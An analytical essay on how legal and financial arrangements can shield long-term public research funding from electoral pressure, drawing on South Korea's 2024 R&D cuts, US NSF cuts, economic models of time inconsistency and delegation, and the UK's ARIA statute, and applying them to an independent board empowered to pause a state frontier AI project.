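# Insulating Long-Term Public Research Funding from Electoral Pressure

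## What does electoral pressure do to public research that takes decades?

Governments pay for scientific research that companies have little reason to fund because its results are uncertain, arrive late and benefit everyone. The money goes to universities, public laboratories and firms, and budgets usually list it under research and development (R&D). Much of the work is slow. In medicine, an average of 17 years passes between a scientific finding and its use, according to a figure Lamberova cites in *The Puzzling Politics of R&D*. Elected governments face voters every few years and decide on research money more often than that.

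Because of this mismatch, governments have tried various forms of insulation, meaning legal or financial arrangements that make a decision harder for the government of the day to change. Whether these arrangements are worth having depends on how much elections damage long-term research, and the evidence on that is more mixed than scientists' complaints suggest.

### The yearly budget

Most democracies fund research on a yearly cycle, and South Korea's is typical. Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Refutes Opposition's Claim of 'R&D Budget Increase for Election Purposes'* (2024) describes the steps: the government chooses its investment priorities in March, ministries submit their requests in May, expert committees and a coordinating office in the science ministry divide the money by June, and the finance ministry settles the government's proposal in August. Parliament then debates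 the proposal until December. According to The Korea Times' *Rival parties reach agreement on $623.8 bil. budget for 2027* (2026), the two main parties agreed on the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, hours before the legal deadline, so laboratories learned in December what they could spend from January.

In the United States the president proposes a budget, but Congress decides through appropriations, laws that allow the government to spend a given sum for a given purpose and period. A president's long-term plan is therefore not binding. In 2006 George W. Bush announced a programme to double spending on basic research over ten years. Congress did not appropriate the money, and federal research spending stagnated and then fell behind inflation, as Filippetti and Vezzani recount in *The political economy of public research* (2020).

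A twenty-year project has to get through twenty of these annual rounds. In the United States it also spans five presidential elections and ten House elections. In South Korea, where presidents serve a single five-year term, it has to last through four or five presidents. The project can suffer even if none of them is hostile to science, because one may want to spend the money on something else.

### Two kinds of electoral pressure

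Elections can hurt long research in two ways, which people often run together.

A new government may cancel its predecessor's research projects because they are identified with the predecessor and because ending them frees money for its own plans. In *누군가 과학의 미래를 묻는다면?*, the South Korean science journalist 정 (Jeong, 2026) blames the five-year presidency for science policy that shifts abruptly with every change of government. In another column, *R&D, 개혁·개혁 외치는데 제자리로 돌아오는 이유는?*, 정 (2026) lists the versions of the science ministry that three successive presidents created in 2008, 2013 and 2017, each with a different name and a different mix of science, education and information technology.

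Even without a change of power, a government may favour whatever shows results before the next election. Filippetti and Vezzani give three reasons. Voters find distant benefits hard to estimate and so prefer near ones. Politicians want projects they can take credit for, and a new local road is easier to claim than a discovery fifteen years away. Interest groups with short horizons also press for quick results. The problem resembles what economists call time inconsistency, where a policy that looked best when a government promised it is no longer attractive when the time comes to carry it out.

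A protection meant to stop a new government from cancelling research has to outlast the people who wrote it. If the aim is to stop a sitting government from chasing quick results, the protection has to bind the people who wrote it while they are still in office.

### How strong is the evidence?

Economists understand fairly well how elections affect budgets in general. Veiga and Veiga (2014) studied central government accounts for up to 107 countries between 1975 and 2010 and found that, under some political conditions, governments loosened their budgets for elections. They cut taxes and raised current spending (wages, benefits, day-to-day services) more than capital investment. In mature democracies, budget totals did not change, but governments moved money between categories. Bove and Efthyvoulou's *Political Cycles in Public Expenditure* (2013) found a similar pattern in 22 countries of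 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Between 1988 and 2008, their governments tended to shift spending from the military towards social programs at election times.

All this applies to research only by analogy. Like capital investment, research pays off late, but much of its funding goes to salaries, which accountants usually class as current spending.

There is little direct evidence of how electoral pressure affects long-term public research. Lamberova searched for studies of the political incentives to fund research and reports finding none. Using OECD statistics on 41 countries, Filippetti and Vezzani found that parliamentary systems, proportional electoral rules and two-chamber legislatures are associated with higher public spending on research. Estimates from a smaller set of OECD countries show the opposite for electoral rules. These findings concern how much countries spend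 and do not show whether a given country's research budget dips as an election approaches.

Lamberova's results suggest that electoral pressure might not discourage research spending. She argues that voters treat such spending as a sign of competence, and models this as a game. A leader knows whether she is competent, but voters don't. She chooses between a safe project with a certain and immediate return and a research project that can succeed only if she is competent. Voters see her choice but not the outcome before they vote. If a competent leader's expected return from research, discounted for delay, exceeds the safe return, and the safe return exceeds the value of staying in office, then only competent leaders choose research and voters re-elect them. If holding office is worth more than the safe return, incompetent leaders choose research too, and voters learn nothing from the choice.

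The data fit the idea reasonably well. In OECD countries, governments that raised research funding had higher approval, and the effect was larger than for education. In survey experiments in the United States and Russia, people rated politicians who favoured research as more competent than those who put infrastructure or education first. In the American sample, favouring research did not make people expect a better economy. In this model, voters reward the decision to invest, so a leader who quietly keeps a predecessor's project going for another four years sends no signal of competence.

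The economy, rather than elections, explains some of the swings in public research funding. Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises*, studied 28 OECD countries from 1995 to 2017 and found that public research spending on average rises and falls with the economy, so a cut that follows an election may be the result of a recession.

It is plausible that research budgets regularly dip in election years, but the evidence is weak. The best of it concerns other kinds of spending, and Lamberova's approval figures are evidence against such a dip. The evidence that changes of government harm long-term research comes from individual episodes, including two large recent ones.

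### South Korea's cut and its reversal

South Korea is one of the world's most research-intensive economies, with public and private R&D totalling 5.21% of gross domestic product in 2022, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Unleashing Synergy or Accelerating Fragmentation?*. In June 2023, a year after taking office, President Yoon Suk Yeol unexpectedly told officials to reconsider state research projects from scratch and to root out what he called a cartel protecting its vested interests. Two months later, the science ministry announced that spending on major research programmes would fall by 13.9% in 2024, from 24.9 trillion won to 21.5 trillion, as Park reported in *Gov't criticized for neglecting future growth by slashing R&D budget* (2023).

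Sources disagree on how much South Korea cut its research budget in 2024. Daum's *Presidential office names new senior science secretary in R&D push* (2024) gives a final budget of 26.5 trillion won (about $20 billion), down 15% from 2023. University of Seoul's *2026년도 R&D 예산 규모 및 전략* (2025), a summary of science ministry figures, gives the same budget but a fall of only 9.4%. The percentages imply different totals for 2023, roughly 31 trillion won and 29.3 trillion won. Either figure is a very large drop for a country that had been raising research spending for decades.

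The effect on laboratories is clearer because the science ministry later surveyed it. 정 (2026), in *윤석열의 'R&D 예산 삭감' 폭거, 재발 방지 대책이 없다?*, reported the results from a parliamentary hearing in October 2026. The survey covered 33,156 projects across 28 ministries and agencies that were due to continue into 2024. Of these, 23,155 (69.8%) had their funding cut, by a total of 3.48 trillion won, or about a third. The number of researchers taking part fell by 8,631. Among the science ministry's own 12,421 continuing projects, 93.7% shrank, but only 73 stopped altogether. The government mostly kept projects going with too little money, which is less visible than cancelling them and may be almost as wasteful.

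Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration's R&D Budget Cuts Spark Backlash* reports that the cuts ended 200 research projects at small firms early, after 70.3 billion won had already been spent on them. Hong Sung-ju of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state think tank, told a forum that newcomers bore most of the shock while large established institutions were relatively safe.

The reversal began before Yoon left office. In early April 2024, days before a general election, his office promised the largest research budget ever for 2025. Opposition parties called it electioneering. The office replied that it had consistently supported the increase since the previous November, and that it could not give figures until the budget process produced them in August. Voters therefore could not check the promise until after the election. The 2025 budget came to 29.7 trillion won, which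 Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's R&D Budget 29.7 Trillion Won* compared with a previous record of 29.3 trillion in 2023. Under the wider count of 2023 spending, the 2025 budget was not a record.

Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, went much further. His government planned 35.3 trillion won for 2026, an increase of 19.3% (Asia Business Daily, *Next Year's R&D Budget Hits Record 35 Trillion Won*, 2025). Parliament approved 39.4 trillion won for 2027 on 2 December 2026, up another 11% (정, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*, 2026).

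Research recovers more slowly than the overall budget, though. The number of basic research projects fell from about 14,000 in 2023 to 13,000 in 2024 and 11,000 in 2025, even though the overall budget rose again in 2025. Yoon's government had also abolished a scheme of small grants for basic research. The replacement scheme, which offers grants of up to five years instead of three, started paying only in September 2026. A researcher who lost a grant in 2024 had to wait more than two years for the replacement, and many young scientists probably did not wait that long.

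Elections do not always work against research budgets, and in this case the two kinds of pressure pushed in opposite directions. A fairly new president cut work that he had largely inherited. In April 2024, with a vote approaching, he promised more money for research, much as Lamberova's theory would predict.

The present government says it wants to prevent a repeat. According to Financial News (2026), its budget minister acknowledged in May 2026 that the earlier cuts had been made without enough review or consultation, and promised planning that would keep research going through political change. The safeguards so far are weak. According to 정 (2026), in *R&D 예산 삭감 '후폭풍'…방지대책 어디까지*, a bill before parliament would require the government to "endeavour" to spend at least 5% of its budget on research, with no penalty for missing the target. The 2027 budget proposal allocated about 4.8%. A rule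 against cutting continuing projects exists only as an understanding between ministries and as wording in budget documents, without legal force.

### The National Science Foundation in 2025 and 2026

The National Science Foundation, a US agency with a budget of about $9 billion, funds much of the country's basic research outside medicine. In May 2025, four months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, his administration proposed cutting $5 billion from the foundation. Congress rejected the proposal, but the administration again asked for a cut of more than half for the 2027 fiscal year.

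Appropriations alone suggest that Congress protected basic science, but grant awards fell in 2025. Eos (2026), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the NSF granted scientists 51% less funding that year than its average for 2015 to 2024, and that it terminated hundreds of active grants. The magazine did not explain how it calculated the 51%, and a count that stopped before the end of the year would exaggerate the fall. Even a much smaller drop would matter, because Congress had not agreed to the cut. In February 2026, the foundation's leaders told its governing board that they were also seeking to reduce the number of calls for proposals. Two months later, the White House dismissed the entire board.

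South Korea's president cut research through the budget, with parliament's approval. In the United States, the executive could shrink research without a budget cut by making fewer awards and ending existing ones. Guaranteeing only the appropriation would not have prevented most of that reduction.

### State AI projects and the decision to pause

The same American administration has been generous to research of its own choosing. In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence. The agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). In October the department added $159 million in second-phase awards, according to Graham's *Energy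 debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). On the day of the July announcement, the president's science adviser published a report urging the government to shift research money from universities to individual scientists and systems ready for AI. A later government might therefore want to undo Genesis.

Genesis pays scientists to use AI, so it is not a state AI project in the sense that matters for a pause. A state AI project of that kind is a programme that a government owns or directs and that itself trains the most capable AI models of the moment, known as "frontier" models. Training is the long and expensive computation that gives a model its abilities. Some Genesis projects may train specialised models, but that is far from training frontier models.

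As far as is publicly known, companies, not governments, train frontier models at the end of 2026. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release such a model, and compares this concentration of power with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Other governments spend heavily on AI without taking over the work. South Korea's 2026 plan put 2.3 trillion won into AI, double the previous year's amount, partly to help the country acquire its own large general-purpose models.

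Still, a state project is no longer just speculation. In 2024, as Gibbons recounts, a commission that advises Congress on China urged the United States to race for advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. In February 2025, the US energy secretary described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". If a government did build such a project, someone might one day need to make a pause decision, meaning a decision to halt training or use of a model, withhold approval for the next stage, or keep a halt in force.

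A pause would face much the same electoral pressure as slow research. It would immediately leave computing centres idle and might let rivals catch up. Its benefit would be an accident that does not happen, which politicians cannot show to voters. A government nearing an election would be tempted to resume early, and a new government could lift its predecessor's pause as easily as Yoon's government shrank the projects it inherited.

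The obvious remedies for research do not suit a state AI project, because they would make it harder to stop. If South Korea's rule against cutting continuing projects had the force of law and covered such a project, it would shield the project from a president with an urgent reason to halt it. Yearly budgets harm long-term research, but they also give a legislature a regular chance to stop a programme by withholding money. Ten years of guaranteed funding would remove that chance.

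An arrangement that protects a programme's funding very well makes the programme hard to stop, and it can leave a pause less protected than before. A pause is protected when someone can stop the programme and keep it stopped, even if a government badly wants to restart it.

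## When should a decision be taken out of politicians' hands?

Keeping a programme stopped against a government's wishes requires giving somebody other than the government a say over it. Economists have asked since the 1970s when that is a good idea. Most of them were studying inflation, asking why governments that prefer stable prices often fail to deliver them and whether an independent central banker would do better. Some of their reasoning also applies to research budgets and to a pause in a state AI project, though some of it counts against an independent body.

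### Promises that nobody believes

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government gets poor results by choosing the best available action at each moment, which is how economists used to think of policy. This is true even when everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its actions will do. People decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow, and a government that always does what is best at the moment cannot influence those guesses.

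Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses are standing, dams to protect them are worth the money. The government announces that it will build no dams. Buyers can see that it will change its mind, so they build houses anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this problem, which is called time inconsistency.

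The general argument needs only two periods, in which the government chooses policies π1 and then π2, and the public makes decisions x1 and then x2. By the time the government chooses π2, x1 has already happened, so the government takes it as fixed. But x1 depended on what people expected π2 to be. A government that decides one step at a time ignores this influence, so it reaches the best outcome only if π2 has no effect on x1 or if a change in x1 would not affect welfare.

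Kydland and Prescott assume that unemployment falls below its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected. A government is therefore tempted to create a little unexpected inflation, but people see this coming and expect more inflation from the start. Prices end up rising too fast, and unemployment is no lower. The background paper to their 2004 Nobel Prize mentions tax rates as another case of this problem.

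Patents involve a similar problem. Once something has been invented, everyone gains if anyone may copy it, but if governments allowed this, few people would keep inventing. Scientists also depend on future governments when they spend ten years learning a speciality in the expectation that it will be funded. South Korea's cuts to continuing projects in 2024 gave students a reason to doubt promises of future funding, even from ministers who mean them.

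A promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose a government announces that it will halt training if a model fails a safety test. The project's managers expect the government to go ahead anyway, because the computing centre will be running and a rival will be close behind. So they spend little on making the model safe and make no plans for a halt. When the model fails, stopping is more expensive than it needed to be, and going ahead may look best even to a government that takes the danger seriously.

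Kydland and Prescott say the failure "is not due to myopia", because the government in their model weighs the whole future correctly. But most of the electoral pressure on research is myopia. Short-sightedness is probably the larger problem for a pause, because a government that counts only what happens before the next election will refuse to pause even if nobody's behaviour depends on what it promised.

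Kydland and Prescott's remedy would help with both. They recommend simple rules, so that the public can see when a government breaks one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only two years later. If a decision to resume a halted AI programme took effect after two years, an election for the US House of Representatives would always fall in between. The delay would have to apply only to resuming, since a two-year delay on stopping would be dangerous. The weak point is the exception for emergencies, because a government eager to resume would call a rival's progress an emergency, and it might sometimes be right.

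### Appointing someone stricter

No rule can cover every situation, so a government may prefer to appoint someone with judgement. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by choosing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation. Because people know this, they expect low inflation, and inflation is low as a result.

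The drawback appears when a shock such as a jump in oil prices raises inflation and threatens jobs at the same time. Most people would accept some extra inflation to protect employment. The strict banker accepts less, so employment swings more than it should.

Rogoff concludes that the best central banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, and his reasoning is useful beyond monetary policy. A central banker who shares society's priorities exactly already responds to an oil shock in the best way. Making her slightly stricter therefore worsens that response very little, while it lowers the unwanted inflation of ordinary years, so some extra strictness is always worthwhile. A central banker who cares only about inflation has removed the unwanted inflation entirely. Making her slightly more lenient does almost no harm through higher inflation and improves her response to shocks,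 so the best choice lies between the two.

If a board can pause an AI project, this is a reason not to appoint members who care only about preventing accidents. They would keep the project paused even when the pause was causing serious harm, for instance if hospitals under cyberattack needed the model to find flaws in their software.

It is less clear whether the board should be stricter than the public. Rogoff's central banker must be stricter because her strictness lowers expected inflation. If the only problem is a short-sighted government, board members who weigh the future as the public does would be enough. Extra strictness is worthwhile only if the project's managers would otherwise gamble on the board being lenient.

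### An override with a price

The strictness of Rogoff's banker does the most damage in a crisis. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government appoint a strict banker but keep the option of dismissing or overruling her, at a penalty to itself. In ordinary times the penalty is large enough to deter interference. In an extreme crisis overruling her would be worth the penalty, and since the banker knows this, she gives way far enough to keep her independence. The option can therefore work without being used. If the government can set both the banker's strictness and the penalty in advance, this arrangement works better than appointing a banker whom nobody can overrule.

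Suppose a pause costs C = 5 now and averts a loss of L = 1,000 that would otherwise happen with probability p = 2%. The pause saves 20 on average, so the public's net gain is 15. But the benefit comes late, and the government counts only a share s = 0.2 of it. It therefore weighs a benefit of 4 against a cost of 5 and does not pause. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real AI systems.

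Now suppose a board can order the pause, and a government that overrules it loses k through lost votes, resignations and fights in parliament. Overruling the board saves the government C but gives up the part of the benefit it cares about, so the government does it only if C − s·p·L is larger than k. If k = 3, the pause stands, because the government would gain only 1 by overruling the board. Suppose instead that the board mistakenly pauses the project over a danger of 0.1%. That pause saves 1 on average and costs 5. The government counts the benefit as 0.2, so it overrules the board because the gain of 4.8 is larger than k.

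| Cost of an override (k) | Danger of 2% (public gains 15 from the pause) | Danger of 0.7% (public gains 2) | Danger of 0.1% (public loses 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Government reverses it | Government reverses it | Government reverses it |
| 3 | Pause stands | Government reverses it | Government reverses it |
| 4 | Pause stands | Pause stands | Government reverses it |
| 10 | Pause stands | Pause stands | Pause stands |

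When k is close to zero, the board is only an adviser. When k is above 5, the government never overrules the board, even if it paused the work over an imaginary danger, because doing so cannot save more than the whole cost of the pause.

An override cost of 4 gets every case right. A cost of 3 is slightly too low, since it lets the government reverse a worthwhile pause when the danger is 0.7%. The public wants the pause when p·L is larger than C, and the government leaves it alone when s·p·L is at least C − k. These two conditions coincide when k = C(1 − s), which here is 5 × 0.8 = 4. The formula contains neither the probability nor the size of the accident, so whoever sets the override cost needs to know only how much a pause costs and how short-sighted the government is.

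A fixed price gives the least protection when the pressure to reverse a pause is greatest, because the cost of the pause and the weight the government gives to later benefits can both change after parliament has set the price. If a rival catches up and the cost of the pause against the 2% danger doubles to 10, the government gains 6 by reversing it, which is more than a price of 3 or 4. The public would still gain 10 from keeping the pause. If an election approaches and the government counts only a twentieth of the later benefit, it gains 4 by reversing the pause at its original cost, so a price of 3 no longer stops it.

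The example also assumes that the government believes the board. If the danger is 2% but ministers think it is 0.1%, they expect to gain 4.8 from an override, which is more than its cost of 4, so they will override. A cost high enough to stop them would also stop governments from correcting nearly all of the board's mistakes. A costly override therefore does much less to restrain a government that thinks the board's scientists are wrong than one that neglects the future.

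The threat of an override changes behaviour before anyone carries it out. A central banker can compromise by letting inflation rise half a point. A board deciding whether to halt a training run has fewer ways to compromise, and a timid one may approve the run to avoid a confrontation, so the public never learns there was a disagreement. The project's managers may also expect the government to override a halt, and keep staff and machines ready to resume the run at once. Economists who modelled fixed exchange rates with escape clauses found a similar hazard. An escape clause can work as intended, but it can also leave a country far worse off than a rate it could never change.

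Voters can help deter an override. In *Court of Public Opinion*, Stephenson (2004) modelled governments that depend on voters and courts that depend on governments. In his model, voters force a government to respect a court's veto if the court's opposition to a law is a more reliable guide for them than the government's support for it. Overruling a pause board with a reputation for good judgement would likewise be politically risky, whatever the statute said. If a board objected to every training run, its objections would give voters very little information, and ministers could ignore them with little risk.

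### Which decisions suit officials whom nobody elects?

So far the case for an independent body has rested on a government's broken promises and short horizon. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, start from a different problem with elections: politicians may do what is popular even when they know it is wrong. Their model has one decision before an election and one after. For each, voters have a favourite option that is more likely right than wrong. An official knows which option is right but may not share the public's interests. A "politician" must win the election to make the second decision, while a "judge" keeps the post regardless.

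A politician who values office more than getting her own way on the first decision picks the popular option regardless of what she knows. Suppose the voters' favourite is right 60% of the time and 70% of officials share the public's interests. Over two decisions with an election between them, a pair of referendums gets 1.2 right on average and a judge gets 1.4. The politician gets 1.3, because she copies the referendum before the election and behaves like a judge after it. Whatever the percentages, she is never better than both alternatives. If she cares more about her legacy than about office, she acts on her convictions, and voters can use the election to remove her if they suspect her interests differ from theirs.

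Elections also work well if voters are likely to learn before they vote whether the first decision was right. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who do not face election are most useful when voters know little about the subject, good information is hard to get, and a decision's results are slow to appear.

A pause decision seems to meet all of these conditions. Few voters can judge a safety test on a frontier AI model, and finding out whether the model is dangerous takes expensive expert work. If a pause succeeds, voters have no result to observe, which is worse than having to wait for one. An elected government might still choose to pause, because politicians in the theoretical model do whatever is popular, and a public frightened of AI would push them towards a halt. A board would then be useful because it could instead say that an AI model is safe enough for work to continue.

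Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. They argue that when the stakes are high, a leader panders less because she cares more about her place in history than the next vote, and voters can still remove her. Halting the country's most powerful AI project would surely count as important. But they assume that a leader's legacy is equally large whichever option she prefers. A president may hope to be remembered for building a powerful AI, but can hardly expect to be remembered for preventing an accident. If concern for legacy favours building, the importance of the decision protects a pause less than their model implies.

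They add that unelected officials, such as judges, should have narrower powers than elected ones, because only elected officials' choices help voters decide whom to keep in office. For an AI project, this is a reason to prefer a board that can approve or refuse a defined next step over one that runs AI policy.

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, are less optimistic about slow feedback. In Maskin and Tirole's model, judges act on conviction and need no supervision. Alesina and Tabellini instead assume that senior officials work hard so that their professional peers will think they are capable, and that politicians work hard to do well enough to be re-elected. In both cases, outsiders see only the result, which depends on ability, effort and luck.

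Officials do better than politicians where ability varies widely, as it tends to in difficult technical work. A good result is then strong evidence of ability, so an official who wants to look able puts in more effort. A politician puts in less, because her chance of meeting the voters' standard depends more on her ability and less on her effort. When results are mostly luck, however, both put in less effort, and the two economists conclude that poor monitoring alone is no reason to prefer either.

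Their formulas imply a weaker incentive for the official than this conclusion suggests. The strength of her incentive is the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and luck, while the politician's falls only with the square root of that combined variance. If the variance of ability is 1 and that of luck rises from 1 to 9, the official's incentive drops from 0.5 to 0.1 and the politician's from about 0.28 to 0.13. The scale of these figures is arbitrary, but the official's incentive always falls by a larger proportion. This is a serious concern for a pause, because nobody can see whether it is succeeding, and a careless board would look much the same as a careful one for years.

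Publishing a board's reasoning may help, because outside scientists could then check how it interpreted a safety test, even if no accident ever showed whether it was right. Alesina and Tabellini point out that fellow professionals can judge technical work better than voters can.

Decisions about who gets what raise a separate difficulty. In a simple version of the model, a policymaker divides a cake among three voters. A politician needs to please only two of them, so she gives them half each and the third nothing, and makes less effort to produce a large cake. Voters who do not know whether they will be left out prefer an official, provided that the law can instruct her to divide the cake fairly. If she can divide it as she likes, cautious voters are better off with the politician, who at least looks after two of the three. Alesina and Tabellini cite evidence from India, where an independent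 commission and a commission of politicians both distribute money to the states. The independent commission's transfers matched the official criteria of fairness better.

Some groups lose out from a pause, including the project's staff, the region with the computing centre, and perhaps the armed forces. A law could require a board to halt any model that fails a stated test, but a fair rule for weighing the danger of an accident against the danger of falling behind a hostile country would be much harder to write.

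Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, the sequel to that paper, extended the comparison to policymakers with several tasks. They prefer unelected officials where short-termism or time inconsistency is a problem, or where vested interests have a lot at stake. They prefer politicians where society's wishes are uncertain and flexibility is valuable, or where the losers need compensation. Conditions on both sides apply to a pause in a state AI project.

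The decision can also be divided. As Alesina and Tabellini note, British politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. A parliament could likewise decide how much risk is acceptable and how to compensate the losers, and leave a board to judge whether a given AI model exceeds the limit. This division would be harder to maintain than the one for inflation, because nobody can measure the probability of an AI accident the way statisticians measure inflation every month. When experts disagree about whether that probability is 0.1% or 2%, the board's estimate determines whether the project stops, so the board makes most of the political decision as well as the technical one.

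### The democratic objection

A board that can halt a national project against an elected government's will has great power, and voters cannot remove its members. In Maskin and Tirole's model, an official makes two decisions. If 30% of officials want something other than what the public wants, voters who appoint a judge have a 30% chance of getting one who decides against their interests both times. With a politician, they have a chance to notice and vote her out. Shorter terms reduce the risk of being stuck with one bad appointment, but they also give the government more opportunities to choose somebody compliant.

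Even with better appointments, delegation faces a deeper objection. Economists who model delegation usually assume that each decision has a right answer, or at least an agreed measure of welfare. But there may be no right answer to how much danger a country should accept to stay ahead of a rival. In that case the public is entitled to decide, even if it decides badly.

Defenders of independent bodies can reply that binding oneself is also a democratic choice. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a majority of workers who could vote to seize the wealth of the rich. The workers might rationally prefer a constitution that forbids this, because the rich would then save and invest more and wages would rise. The reply is weaker when one generation binds the next, since the voters living under the limit are not the ones who chose it. An override partly answers this objection. In the example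 above, a government could always end the pause, but it would have to do so openly and accept a loss of 3 or 4.

Independent officials may also protect people whom a majority overlooks. Maskin and Tirole extend their model to an option that benefits the majority but may badly hurt a minority. Judges do best when the harm is likely, or large compared with the gain, which is roughly the reasoning behind constitutional courts. Many of the people a severe AI accident would hurt cannot vote because they are children or live abroad. A board might give them more weight than a government would, but only if its members care about both the majority and the minority. In the model, officials who sympathise only with the minority block projects that ought to go ahead, so much depends on who appoints the board.

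The objection is much weaker against a power to stop than against a power to continue. If a government wants to halt its own AI project for fear of an accident, it is hard to see what would entitle an unelected board to keep the project running. A country can also lift an unnecessary pause the next year, having lost time and money, but it may be unable to undo an accident. The delegation models leave out this difference, and it is a good reason to insulate the decision to halt from politics but leave the decision to continue to politicians.

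Governments may not agree to such a board when one is needed. Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians never want to hand over decisions about who gets what, because distributing benefits helps them win elections. A running AI project distributes contracts, jobs and prestige. Ministers would more easily accept limits before the project exists, when nobody knows who would lose from a pause.

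## How independent are ARIA and DARPA?

Parliament tried to limit ministers' control over the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) when it created the agency in 2022, before there were any projects or contracts to dispute. ARIA funds research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. It is an arm's-length body, meaning it spends public money but makes its own decisions without day-to-day instruction from ministers. Its founders modelled it on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military research agency that built the forerunner of the internet.

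ARIA's statute restrains ministers, but the agency is only a few years old. DARPA has almost no legal protection, yet its staff have mostly chosen their own projects since 1958.

### What ministers may and may not do to ARIA

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ministers no general power to tell ARIA what to fund. By contrast, the 2017 law behind UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, allows ministers to direct how UKRI allocates its grant.

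The exception is section 5, which lets a minister direct ARIA in any of its functions if the minister considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". ARIA must obey. "Expedient" is a low bar, the Act does not define national security, and the minister need not publish the direction. A court could review it, but British judges usually defer to ministers on national security. When the government introduced the bill, Times Higher Education's *Ministers give ‘high-risk’ science funder 10 years to prove worth* (2021) described this as a power to close programmes and end collaborations, but the wording would also let a minister make ARIA continue work it wanted to stop.

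National security also limits what ministers can do about the chief executive, but not what they can do about the chair:

| | Chair | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The minister | The minister for the first one, then the chair |
| When the minister can block the choice | Not applicable | Only for national security |
| When the minister can remove | On any ground the minister considers appropriate | Only for national security |
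| Who sets the pay | The minister | The minister for the first one, then the chair with the minister's consent |
| Length of term | Whatever the minister agrees | Up to five years, at most twice |

ARIA's chair and other non-executive members have no removal protection, a rule that lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes. The exception is the government's chief scientific adviser, who sits on the board automatically. Non-executives must form the majority of the board, and the chair appoints the executives. A government that is prepared to replace people can therefore change ARIA's direction without issuing instructions, although it would have to wait for the chief executive's term to end or for a new chair to force the chief executive out.

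The minister also has a less obvious lever in pay, because the power to approve salaries is not limited to national security grounds. ARIA recruits from technology companies and pays accordingly. According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), its first chief executive, Ilan Gur, received between £380,000 and £385,000 for ten months of that year. In 2022 the chancellor agreed to exempt 24 senior posts from the Treasury's usual pay approvals for ten years, but a later chancellor could withdraw this administrative agreement.

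Under section 3 of the ARIA Act, the agency "may give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. ARIA's chair wrote in the annual report that the Act mandates a high appetite for risk, which is an overstatement because the section permits risk-taking but does not require it. The permission is still useful when a project fails, because auditors and members of parliament cannot complain that ARIA had no authority to take the risk.

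ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a public body for its records. Ministers said in 2021 that the exemption would save administrative time and protect Britain's competitive advantage. It denies journalists a right to ARIA's records, but section 6 of the ARIA Act still entitles ministers to demand information from the agency. The exemption may make ARIA less independent, since outsiders would find it harder to discover that a minister had pressed the agency to drop a project. They can still ask the sponsoring department for any records it holds, and ARIA publishes the names of those it funds unless national security prevents it.

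The ten-year guarantee in section 8 prevents ministers from dissolving ARIA by regulations until 24 February 2032. After that they can, once they have consulted the agency and won a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The guarantee does not bind Parliament, which can repeal any Act at any time, so a government with a solid majority could abolish ARIA next year with a short bill. After February 2032, section 8 will make abolition easier than it would be without the section, because ministers will need only a vote on regulations instead of a new Act.

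### Money

Under section 4, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA, may attach conditions and may ask for the money back. There is no minimum grant, so a government could leave ARIA legally intact and give it nothing. It could also attach conditions about which subjects to study.

The main obstacle to such conditions is the *ARIA Framework Agreement*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then ARIA's sponsoring department, made with ARIA in 2023. DSIT agreed that ARIA, not ministers, would decide on its portfolio of programmes, and that the department would formally review ARIA's performance only after ten years, or earlier with ARIA's consent. The agreement has no legal force. The parties were due to update it by January 2026, but ARIA's annual report, published in July 2026, still refers to the February 2023 version.

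Ministers launched ARIA with £800 million to spend by 2024–25. The agency started slowly and spent only £30.7 million in the last year of that period. The Labour government that took office in 2024 still increased its funding, although ARIA had been a Conservative project and governments often take money away from a body that cannot spend it. The chancellor promised at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030 (*Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, Times Higher Education, 2025). DSIT (2025) then published a plan to raise annual funding from £220 million in 2026–27 to £400 million in 2029–30, for a four-year total of £1.22 billion.

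This is the best evidence so far that ARIA can outlast the politicians who created it. The Act did not require the increase, so the increase is not evidence that the Act works. Cutting ARIA would also save a minister little, because DSIT planned to give UKRI £38.6 billion over the same four years, about 32 times what it planned to give ARIA.

DSIT described its figures as a guide, and the money is available only once Parliament votes it each year. The department's request for 2026–27 matched the plan, at £220 million, according to the accompanying DSIT memorandum. Under the framework agreement, any grant that ARIA has not drawn by the end of the year lapses, although the 2025 plan gives the department some flexibility to move money between years.

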